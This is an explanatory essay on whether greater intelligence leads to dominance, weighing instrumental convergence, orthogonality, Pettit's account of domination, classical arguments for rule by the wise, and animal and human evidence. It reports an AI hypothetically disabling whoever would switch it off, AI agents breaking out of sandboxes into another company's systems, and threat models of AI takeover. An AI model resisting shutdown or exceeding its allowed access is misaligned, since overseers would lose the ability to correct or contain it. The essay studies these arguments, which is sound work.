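# Does greater intelligence imply dominance?

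## The argument from intelligence to dominance

The argument from intelligence to dominance is the inference that a being much more intelligent than those around it will come to dominate them. Dominating others here means having unchecked power over them, even if one never uses it against them. Most people who discuss the argument today have artificial intelligence in mind. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) starts from a remark that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine that far outdid people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would soon leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

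The usual evidence that intelligence leads to dominance is what humans have done to other species. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker lays out the argument in order to reject it. The argument is that people used a moderate lead in intelligence to tame or wipe out other animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or destroyed less advanced ones, so a vastly more intelligent AI would do the same to people.

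The argument from intelligence to dominance contains three claims, and different critics reject different ones.

- **Ability:** a much more intelligent agent could come to dominate the others.
- **Motive:** it would have a reason to, either because it wants to rule or because ruling would help it get something else.
- **Outcome:** nothing would stop it or hold it back, neither the resistance of others nor its own other aims.

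Suppose a bookkeeper at a family bakery is far cleverer about money than the owner. She alone understands the accounts, and she holds all the passwords. Within a year or two she could have the owner depending on her for every decision, and after that she could make the decisions herself. She has the ability to take over but no motive, because she likes to be home by five and sings in a choir, and running a bakery would put an end to both. If her son needed an expensive operation that the bakery's money would pay for, she would have a motive too, but she still might not take over. The owner's sister might start reading the books, or the bookkeeper might drop the idea because she likes the owner. Cleverness doesn't guarantee even the ability, since an equally clever bookkeeper without the passwords would control very little.

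The line between ability and outcome is somewhat blurred, because an agent that others would always stop was arguably never able to dominate them. It helps to use "ability" only for what the agent could achieve if it tried as hard as it could and everyone else carried on as usual. Whether others would notice and respond, and whether the agent's other desires would outweigh any desire to dominate, are then questions about the outcome.

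Philosophers who defend the argument for AI use more steps. Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad (2026) treats as the leading one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the goals people intend than agents that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the faulty agents will seek power over humans; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The last step is about whether domination would be bad, so someone could deny it and still accept the first five.

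### Agents, goals and expected utility

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a rough working definition of an agent as something that has goals in the world and beliefs about it, and that acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. People are agents. A language model on its own is a doubtful case, but it comes much closer when a user gives it an objective and the surrounding software lets it make a plan, carry it out and adjust to what happens.

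A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The bookkeeper's final goal is her son's health, and getting the money is an instrumental goal. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that humans mostly value their own survival for its own sake, whereas an artificial agent might care about surviving only because it cannot finish its task otherwise. Control over others can also be either kind of goal. A person who wants rank or control for its own sake has a dominance drive. The bookkeeper has no such drive, because she takes over the bakery only to pay a surgeon, but the owner still loses the bakery.

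To say what an agent with given goals would choose under uncertainty, theorists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together, and an expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the choice with the highest total. Say the bookkeeper gives her present life a utility of 60, a successful takeover 100, and getting caught 0. If she thinks she has an even chance of success, an attempt is worth

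0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,

which is less than 60, and she leaves the bakery alone. If she becomes so good at covering her tracks that her chance rises to 0.8, the attempt is worth 80 and she goes ahead. Her goals are what they were before; only her skill has changed. But if she also minds what happens to the owner, so that success is worth only 70 to her, the attempt comes to 0.8 × 70 = 56 and she again stays put. Greater skill can tip an agent towards domination, then, and whether it does depends on the utilities.

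People often do not choose like this. Müller and Cannon stress that the theory describes how a rational agent should decide and is of little use for predicting what humans do. Tarsney adopts the theory for artificial agents and concedes that this is a substantive assumption, although standard in the field.

### Two senses of intelligence

In the instrumental sense, intelligence is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to whatever goals an agent has. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than seventy definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning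 in general". None of these definitions specifies which goals are worth having.

The other sense is general intelligence, the broad cognitive ability of a human being, which may well include stepping back from one's goals and asking whether to keep them. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for extinction by AI shifts from one sense to the other. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dislikes the word "general" for a different reason. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he says that human intelligence is highly specialised, a set of abilities that helped one species survive, and cites as proof that a cheap gadget can beat its owner at chess. This is mostly a complaint about vocabulary, since he also has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain.

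Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". If those domains include persuasion, strategy and engineering, the definition already includes much of the claim that a superintelligence could dominate humans. Whether it would want to is a separate question, because outperforming people at every task does not determine an intellect's goals.

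Two of Bostrom's theses have shaped nearly all later discussion of motive. The *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so knowing how intelligent an agent is does not tell you what it ultimately wants. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that attaining some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and having resources, would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals.

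### Who disputes what

Pinker comes closest to rejecting all three claims. He disputes the claim about ability by arguing that intelligence is a collection of separate skills, each of which needs knowledge that an agent can gather only through slow contact with the world. He adds that an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it build its processors and machinery. He disputes the claim about outcome on the grounds that engineers test what they build and work within the laws and norms of their society. LeCun concedes more about ability but still expects humans to stay in control. He compares scientists' future relationship with AI systems to a supervisor's with brilliant doctoral students, and says "we will still be their boss".

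Some of Pinker's case is out of date. He observed that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab, and he described the systems of the time as confined to narrow, well-defined problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without human direction. The break-in falls far short of AI ruling people, but it makes the record so far less reassuring.

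The sharpest disagreement is over motive. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador deny that intelligence by itself produces a drive to dominate. Pinker (2015) had already made the same point in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, saying that those who predict AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources because it is a product of natural selection, which is competitive, and that a machine need not share this history.

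Russell, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro reply that the motive needs no such history, because it can arise from almost any goal. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off before it does so. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It works peaceably alongside people as long as that yields the most digits, and turns on them when it expects destroying them to yield more. Omohundro's term "basic drives" is confusing, because these are only tendencies that an AI system will have unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which people with all sorts of aims have a reason to do even though nobody feels an urge to.

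So LeCun, Zador and Pinker deny that intelligence brings a drive to dominate, but Russell, Bostrom and Omohundro never said that it did. The two sides even share a premise. LeCun and Zador hold that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself, and Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Either remark could be used to explain the orthogonality thesis. LeCun finds the premise reassuring because the people who build an AI get to choose what it wants, while Bostrom takes it as a warning that great intelligence does not guarantee kindness or any other value that people associate with wisdom.

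They disagree mainly about whether builders can choose goals well enough that dominating people never becomes a useful means to them. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange on this question from 2019. LeCun argued that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and he compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. He added that instrumental goals push an agent much less strongly than the goals its makers build in. Russell answered that engineers choose wrong objectives all the time. His example was LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had tuned its platform to maximise clicks and later had to stop. The example supports both men, because Facebook chose the wrong objective but then corrected it, though the system had no means of resisting the correction.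 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle the gap between a machine's goals and their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of closing it and that Russell, with human survival at stake, would not.

LeCun has not changed his view since. He told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the agents did exactly what their makers had asked and the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". This is a good reason to think that no dominance drive was at work, but a weaker reason for calm, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers while carrying out an assigned task is roughly what one would expect from Russell's and Bostrom's arguments.

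Several philosophers doubt that Russell and Bostrom have proved their answer. Thorstad separates three claims that the convergence thesis tends to combine: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The example is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that agents will sacrifice everything else for something just because it is useful. It is less reassuring about an agent whose other values nobody has been able to check, and Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim.

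J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He finds that rationality then biases the agent towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. Such a bias is weaker than a plan to take over. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, arguing that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

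Tarsney takes a middle position. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but that the claim often predicts little, because it is frequently impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the closer an agent is to being able to dominate, the safer it is to guess that it has a motive to do so.

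## What dominance means

People use "dominance" to mean at least four things, and how close an agent is to dominating others depends on which is meant. The first is the dominance drive. The second is control, the ability to settle what happens even when others oppose it. The third, which many political philosophers call "domination", is unchecked power, whether or not it is used. The fourth is a claimed right to rule, which would give others a duty to obey.

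Someone can have some of these without the others. A twelve-year-old picks on the two or three classmates smaller than he is. He badly wants to be on top, but he seldom gets his way, because most of the others can push him back and a teacher can send him home. A zookeeper decides nearly everything for a chimpanzee, including what it eats and whether it breeds, and she took the job because she likes animals. A slave-owner, bored by the plantation he inherited, reads in his study and leaves the people he owns alone. A village doctor gives such good advice that nobody has turned it down in thirty years.

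| | Dominance drive | Control | Domination | Claim to a right to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully of low rank | Yes | Very little | Only over the smallest children, out of a teacher's sight | None |
| Zookeeper | Not needed | Nearly complete | Probably, shared with her employers and the state | Most visitors assume one |
| Kindly slave-owner | Not needed | Complete whenever he wants it | Yes | Yes, under the law of the time |
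| Doctor | Not needed | No, only influence | No, while patients can refuse | None |

The village does whatever the doctor recommends because her patients agree with her, though someone who looked only at the village's decisions might conclude that she ran it. If a patient decided to keep smoking, she could do nothing about it. Psychologists would call her standing prestige rather than dominance. Her position would change if she owned the only pharmacy for a hundred miles, since the sick are vulnerable to those who control what they need to get well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). An AI whose advice everyone takes starts out with the doctor's kind of influence, but stays in that position only as long as people could manage without it.

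It is less clear whether the zookeeper dominates the chimpanzee. Theorists generally agree that only agents can be dominated, and a chimpanzee is plausibly an agent because it acts on beliefs and desires. The keeper answers to a director and to inspectors, so her power has limits. But the chimpanzee can't complain to the inspectors, and only humans decide how strict the inspectors are. The chimpanzee is therefore subject to unchecked human power, but people it will never meet hold most of that power.

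Pinker and LeCun deny that intelligence gives an agent the drive to dominate. Of the four, only the bully clearly has this drive, and he has far less power than the slave-owner or the zookeeper.

### Pettit and the kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of domination in *Republicanism* (1997), which revived a Roman idea of freedom. In his account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one or misrepresenting it. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected as they themselves see them. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled", which is clearer because a perfectly predictable master can still have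 arbitrary power. Because domination is a capacity, a kindly master dominates his slaves even when he doesn't interfere with them.

On the rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* argues that this view has odd consequences. A kind master's slaves would have considerable freedom, and more than a cruel master's slaves. A slave who learned to read his master's moods and please him would become freer over time. Pettit's followers reply that such a slave has only become better at living with a master. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

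One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When he refuses to return them that evening, he interferes with her and controls whether she drinks. But he does so on her instructions, and she can have the keys back the next day, so he doesn't dominate her.

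Republican philosophers disagree about what sort of check on power is enough. Frank Lovett thinks that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people living under them had no say in writing them. Pettit thinks those people must share control of the power. If an AI were unable to break a published code of conduct, that alone would reduce its domination of people on Lovett's view, but on Pettit's view much would depend on who could change the code.

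### Restraint by a much stronger agent

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people lost control to computers, they might never regain it, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to the lucky outcome. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare could still do whatever it liked with people, and only its own wishes would stop it. People could not overthrow it as a last resort, the way citizens can overthrow a government. Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The doctor's patients pass this test, but the kindly master's slaves fail it. Sparrow expects that people living under a friendly superintelligence would pander to it much as cats and dogs do to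 their owners.

Restraint may prevent harm without ending domination. An agent shows restraint when it could dominate without giving up too much and does not, but for a very powerful agent there is little difference between being able to dominate and already dominating. Imagine an AI that could take over a country's power grid, courts and army within a week, and that nobody could stop. It has no wish to do so, and continues to answer people's questions. People are far better off than if it had taken over, but they already live at its discretion, which is domination on Pettit's account. To end that domination, the AI would have to accept checks that it could not later remove.

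Pettit holds that an agent's own character can't serve as the check unless it disables the agent in the way a deep-seated neurosis might. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build an AI that could never want to harm people, and also doubts that something so limited would be a genuine agent. The first doubt is more serious. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the second well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less agents.

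Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in mental ability. People can contest an arbitrary decision only if they can recognise it as arbitrary. If they can't follow the reasoning of the agent above them, external checks such as a right of appeal may not help them much.

Critics of Pettit object that he finds domination nearly everywhere. A gentle giant could injure most of his neighbours, and a persuasive talker could cheat gullible people out of their savings, so both would count as dominators even if they never harmed anyone. A nurse would dominate her patients. The usual reply is that domination depends on what someone can do without risking a penalty, and a giant who hits people risks prison. This seems right where the police can stop the giant, but it doesn't apply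 to an agent stronger than the police. Such an agent would still count as a dominator, so the objection has least force in the case that worries Sparrow.

An older objection, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for being safe from interference. On this view, slaves whose kindly master is certain to stay kind are missing nothing. Pettit answers that they still have a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power over them rather than to make him kinder. With human masters the dispute rarely matters in practice, because a kind man can lose his temper, or die and leave the estate to someone less kind. It would matter a great deal with an AI whose good intentions engineers could somehow verify and make permanent, because that could satisfy someone who cares only about safety from interference, but not Pettit.

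Luck instead accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this need be bad. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation with advanced AI. A superintelligence that cannot act against human interests lets this happen, but another that can act against them intervenes. The second dominates humanity, and Luck thinks it is plainly the better one to have. He adds that parents dominate their children and should, and that anyone who wants God to exist has already accepted a far more powerful dominator. The story supports his point, but Luck stipulates that the AI is right and the humans are wrong, which those humans would presumably have denied. He is not confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

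### The right to rule

The claim that superior minds ought to rule is much older than AI. In the 1925 translation of Plato's *Gorgias*, the Athenian Callicles says it is naturally just for a better and wiser man to have "both rule and advantage over the baser people". He is claiming both that the wise should be in charge and that they should get more than others.

In Plato's Gorgias, Socrates uses the example of a doctor to separate deciding how something is shared from getting the largest share. Suppose a crowd of people, some strong and some weak, have a stock of food in common, and one of them is a doctor, who knows more about food than the rest. Perhaps he should share it out, but that doesn't mean he should eat the most, and if he has the weakest constitution he should eat the least. Socrates then asks whether a wise farmer should get a larger share of the seed. Callicles protests that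 he meant people who are wise about public affairs and brave enough to carry out their plans, not cooks and cobblers. Socrates complains that Callicles has defined the superior man first as the stronger, then as the wiser and now as the manlier, and asks whether such men can at least rule themselves.

The doctor example weakens the claim that the wise should have more, but not the claim that they should be in charge. Plato defends that second claim in the *Republic*, where philosophers reluctantly rule the ideal city. In the first book, Socrates says that good people won't take office for money or honour, and accept it mainly because the penalty for refusing is being ruled by someone worse. He later adds that a city is best governed when its rulers are the people least eager to rule. Philosophers would rather study than rule, so they don't fight over power. Plato's wisest people therefore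 have hardly any dominance drive, yet they hold power that the other citizens cannot check. Pettit would have to say that they still dominate the city.

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, used the idea that reason should rule to defend slavery. In the *Politics* he writes that from birth "some are marked out for subjection, others for rule". A natural slave can follow reasoning but can't deliberate independently, and Aristotle thinks such a person is better off with a master, as the body is better off with the soul in command. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019), he treats slaves as a subcategory of human beings and thinks the purpose of owning them is to let the owner live as a contemplative citizen. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the claim that slavery is for the slave's good. Aristotle also admits that war makes slaves of people who are not slaves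 by nature, so even by his own test many masters had no right to their slaves.

Even if Aristotle were right about who reasons best, his conclusion would not follow. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". Knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them. The village doctor's knowledge gives her patients an excellent reason to take her advice, but it does not give her the right to force it on them. Joseph Raz allows the wise a more limited authority, which he considers legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves, as patients can by seeing whether the doctor's other patients recover. Rost doubts that people could judge a superintelligence in the same way.

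### Intelligence as an excuse for domination

Cave (2017), in the Aeon essay *Intelligence*, argues that Aristotle's idea was long used to justify oppression. European colonisers said that the peoples they conquered were less intelligent and so unfit to govern their own lands, and men said much the same about women. Francis Galton, a nineteenth-century pioneer of mental measurement, wanted the cleverest people to have more children and the least clever to have fewer. In the following decades, authorities in Europe and America forcibly sterilised large numbers of women who had done badly on intelligence tests, including 20,000 in California.

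According to *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave 2020), American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and one of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races by intelligence. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws. The 2017 essay gives the impression of an unbroken tradition, from Athens onwards, of justifying rule by intelligence. The later paper partly corrects this by noting that for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans valued piety above cleverness and justified kings by God or birth. The idea came back in the seventeenth century, when colonial powers needed a justification for conquest.

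Cave thinks this history helps explain the fear of AI. He suggests that people who are used to thinking the cleverest belong at the top will naturally expect cleverer machines to push them to the bottom. He also discusses the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 observation that affluent white men gave the loudest warnings about superintelligence. He thinks they have the most to lose because their privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence.

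This is a plausible account of why the inference from intelligence to dominance feels so natural, though Cave offers it as a line of enquiry and does not test it. The history also weakens one piece of evidence for the inference. Pinker's version of the argument uses the example of technologically advanced societies that enslaved or destroyed others. But according to Cave, the conquerors won with superior technology and then treated that technology as proof of superior minds. Their victories are evidence that better ships and guns help one society dominate another, but we can learn little from them about what happens when one side is actually more intelligent. However, an AI might have better weapons too.

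The history can't show that the fear is unfounded, because a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Cave himself says that the abuse of intelligence testing does not discredit the whole science. The most serious argument for the fear also doesn't involve a right to rule. Russell's coffee-fetching robot would have the same reason to disable the person who could switch it off even if nobody had ever believed that the clever deserve to be in charge.

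## Intelligence and rank among animals and people

LeCun and Zador's case against a dominance drive in AI rests on evolution. In Scientific American they accept that intelligence and dominance went together in human history, because our ancestors were often violent primates and the clever ones did better in the contest for rank and offspring. They think this is why people confuse the two. But horns and claws also help an animal win contests, and having horns does not make an animal want to fight. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

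1. The dominance drive is an adaptation, which evolved in some species because animals that sought rank left more offspring.
2. Intelligence is a separate adaptation, which does not bring the drive with it.
3. Natural selection did not shape AI systems, so they had no need to evolve a wish for rank, or even a wish to survive.
4. An intelligent AI therefore need not have a dominance drive.

These premises imply that an AI need not have the drive to dominate, which is a weaker claim than that it won't. LeCun and Zador move from the weaker claim to the stronger one when they ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answer, "It wouldn't." Pinker is a little more careful in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He compares the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will start carrying off cattle. He writes that a designed AI "could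 just as easily" think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Even "just as easily" is too strong, because the odds depend on what designers ask for and how reliably they get it. The jet illustrates well how an ability can exist without the appetite that accompanies it in animals, but a jet has no goals at all, whereas people give AI agents goals every day.

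LeCun later repeated the argument in a social media post, predicting that humans would remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the overall agenda, even after AI systems became more intelligent than people. He wrote that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, that most of those staff don't want to take over, and that people will design AI to be like those staff.

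Lack of ambition is only one reason a brilliant chief of staff doesn't take over. Her boss can fire her, the police can arrest her if she forges his signature, and she can't do the work of the whole office by herself. Some subordinates do take over. Stalin rose through what looked like an administrative job, handling the Communist Party's appointments. A patient and ambitious assistant would be as helpful as a loyal one until she was ready to take over, so her boss could not learn much about her loyalty from her helpfulness. LeCun assumes, but does not show, that people will manage to build loyal assistants.

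### Elephants, orangutans and baboons

The best evidence LeCun and Zador offer is a comparison between male and female elephants. They report that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear ranking and no matriarch. Males have looser social ties and often fight, because only the strongest mate. The sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why one fights for rank and the other doesn't. Orangutans are also among the most intelligent animals, and they live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males only occasionally fight over a female. In his later post, LeCun contrasted orangutans with chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, which live in groups and have a drive to dominate.

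These cases support the second premise. Great intelligence can evolve without much interest in rank, and baboons care a great deal about rank though they aren't obviously cleverer than elephants. A female baboon usually ranks just below her mother, so a dim daughter of a high-ranking mother outranks a bright daughter of a low-ranking one.

The choice of species favours LeCun and Zador's argument. Among African savanna elephants, an old female usually does lead the family. An orangutan has few neighbours to outrank, whereas an AI agent may always work among people and other AI agents. LeCun and Zador give a few examples and no figures. A proper test would measure intelligence and rank-seeking in many species and account for shared ancestry, which partly explains why close relatives such as chimpanzees and humans resemble each other.

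LeCun and Zador also suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This doesn't follow from their examples, because male and female elephants differ in much besides one hormone. It also fits badly with species such as baboons, in which females compete hard for rank, and spotted hyenas, in which females outrank most of the males in their clan. LeCun and Zador's own account of elephants suggests a simpler explanation, that males fight because the winners mate. Animals of either sex may evolve an appetite for rank wherever rank brings mates, food or safety.

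That explanation still separates the drive to dominate from intelligence, but it is less reassuring about AI. Natural selection takes many generations to produce a desire for something useful, whereas an agent that can plan might realize within hours that controlling others is useful.

### Clever people and powerful people

LeCun and Zador say that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". This could be true even if intelligence made people far more ambitious. Suppose the cleverest hundred people in a town of 10,000 adults were each five times as likely as anybody else to run for office. They would still make up only about 5 per cent of the candidates, because there are so few of them, and the claim would be true of that town.

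Evidence of a dominance drive would have to show that more intelligent people are more likely to want power, not just that they are more likely to get it, since they might get it without wanting it. People can gain status by being feared, as a playground bully hopes to, or by being valued for what they know, as a village doctor is. Intelligence could help with either. So if intelligent people held more than their share of leading positions, this would be some evidence that intelligence brings influence, but hardly any that it brings a wish to dominate.

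LeCun's post claims both that the smartest people don't dominate the rest and that they don't especially want to. The second claim matters more to his argument. The first, if true, would also count against the claim that superior intelligence gives an agent the ability to dominate, but only within the narrow range of human intelligence. The gap in intelligence between the cleverest person in a company and her colleagues is much smaller than the gap between humans and gorillas.

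### Cooperation in the laboratory

LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from elephants, we might think of intelligence mainly as an aid to cooperation. Economists have tested something close to this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

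| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 each | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 each |

A player scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the partner does. When the game is repeated, defecting gains the player 2 points in that round, but if the partner then stops cooperating, the player loses 23 points in every later round.

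Proto and colleagues recruited 792 people, mostly students who had never studied game theory, for this game and several others. On the first day each person took a test or questionnaire. To compare intelligence, the researchers sorted players into high-scoring and low-scoring groups using Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, but did not tell them how they had been sorted. Two days later the players met a series of anonymous partners from their own group. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so each pairing lasted four rounds on average.

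In the first five matches, the two groups cooperated about equally often. The high scorers' cooperation rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers' rate stayed at around 40 per cent.

The high scorers do not seem to have been kinder. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session of high scorers. In the stag hunt, a game in which nobody can gain by breaking a working agreement, both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so. The groups differed in the main game, where low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, taking the extra 2 points and spoiling a profitable arrangement. High scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish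 a partner who defected. Proto and colleagues compare the low scorers' lapses to goal neglect, in which a person can recite a rule but still fails to apply it.

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, an older study with a similar result, Jones (2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a common admissions test. Universities with high scores also differ from others in wealth and much else, so Jones's result can't isolate the effect of intelligence. Proto and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because their two groups were otherwise similar. But their "low" group also consisted largely of university students, and the difference between two sets of students is far smaller than the difference between people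 and a superintelligence.

If intelligence mainly improves strategy, intelligent players should cooperate less when cooperation doesn't benefit them. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports this result for a game played only once. But the evidence on single encounters is mixed. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a trust game, in which one player decides how much to hand over and the other decides how much to give back. The more intelligent players handed over more when they moved first. When they moved second, they gave back more than others did to a generous partner and less to a stingy one.

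A later experiment gives more reason to worry about whether a superior mind would be a good partner. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the cleverer players trusted less able partners less. The researchers also used the "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, like a couple who want to go out together but disagree over opera or football. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the cleverer players tried to force the one they preferred. A superintelligent AI would presumably also know that its partners were less able.

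In Proto and colleagues' mixed sessions, people with all levels of intelligence scores played together without knowing one another's scores. The more intelligent players earned more at first, but by the end earnings had nearly evened out, which is evidence against the suspicion that they were exploiting the others. But the rules gave every player the same two moves and the same power to punish. No player could take another's points by force or secure a position where they no longer needed a partner, so the experiments don't show how intelligent players behave when they have the means to dominate.

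### The gorilla problem

Humans and gorillas split from a common ancestor about ten million years ago, and the gorilla's survival now depends on what humans do. Stuart Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the gorilla problem. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes him asking "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

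Hardly anybody has ever wanted to rule gorillas. People cleared forest for farms, dug mines and hunted for meat in places where gorillas happened to live. Some people now work hard to protect them, which shows that humans can treat a weaker species well, but the gorillas have no say in that either. If everyone lost all interest in rank tomorrow, humans would still decide what happens to gorillas. This is a serious difficulty for LeCun, Zador and Pinker, because humans dominate gorillas without having a drive to dominate them in particular.

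Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of his work with Friederich, replies that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas. The people who cleared the forest wanted food, land and a future for their children, and an AI with no evolutionary history need not want any of those things. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that the word "goal" has two very different meanings. Evolved creatures have standing drives, bound up with a sense of self and an urge to survive. The goals that people program into a machine are narrow and depend on context, and the machine does nothing until somebody asks it for something.

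Boudry is right that the gorillas suffered from evolved human wants. But a logger fells trees because he wants wages, and a machine told to produce timber would fell the same trees while wanting nothing in the everyday sense. The gorillas lose their forest either way, because both tasks use up what the gorillas need. Boudry's distinction matters more when somebody tells the machine to stop. A creature with a standing urge to survive would resist, and a machine without one might not, unless stopping would keep it from finishing its task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had only an assigned task.

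The case also creates a difficulty for those who fear AI. A lone human without tools is no match for a silverback gorilla. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and they attribute human dominance above all to *collective* intelligence. Rifles and chainsaws exist because each generation learned from the last and large numbers of people worked together to make and use them. Humans had much the same brains long before they had anything like this power. A single AI, however brilliant, would not get the equivalent of farms, factories and armies from its intelligence alone.

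That is only mildly reassuring, because AI systems might be very good at collective intelligence. A human child needs years of schooling to absorb what earlier generations learned, while developers can copy a trained model in minutes. Cooperation can also lead to domination, since humans gained power over other species by cooperating with each other. If intelligence makes AI systems more cooperative, much will depend on whether they treat people as partners.

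### Whether competition would breed selfish AI

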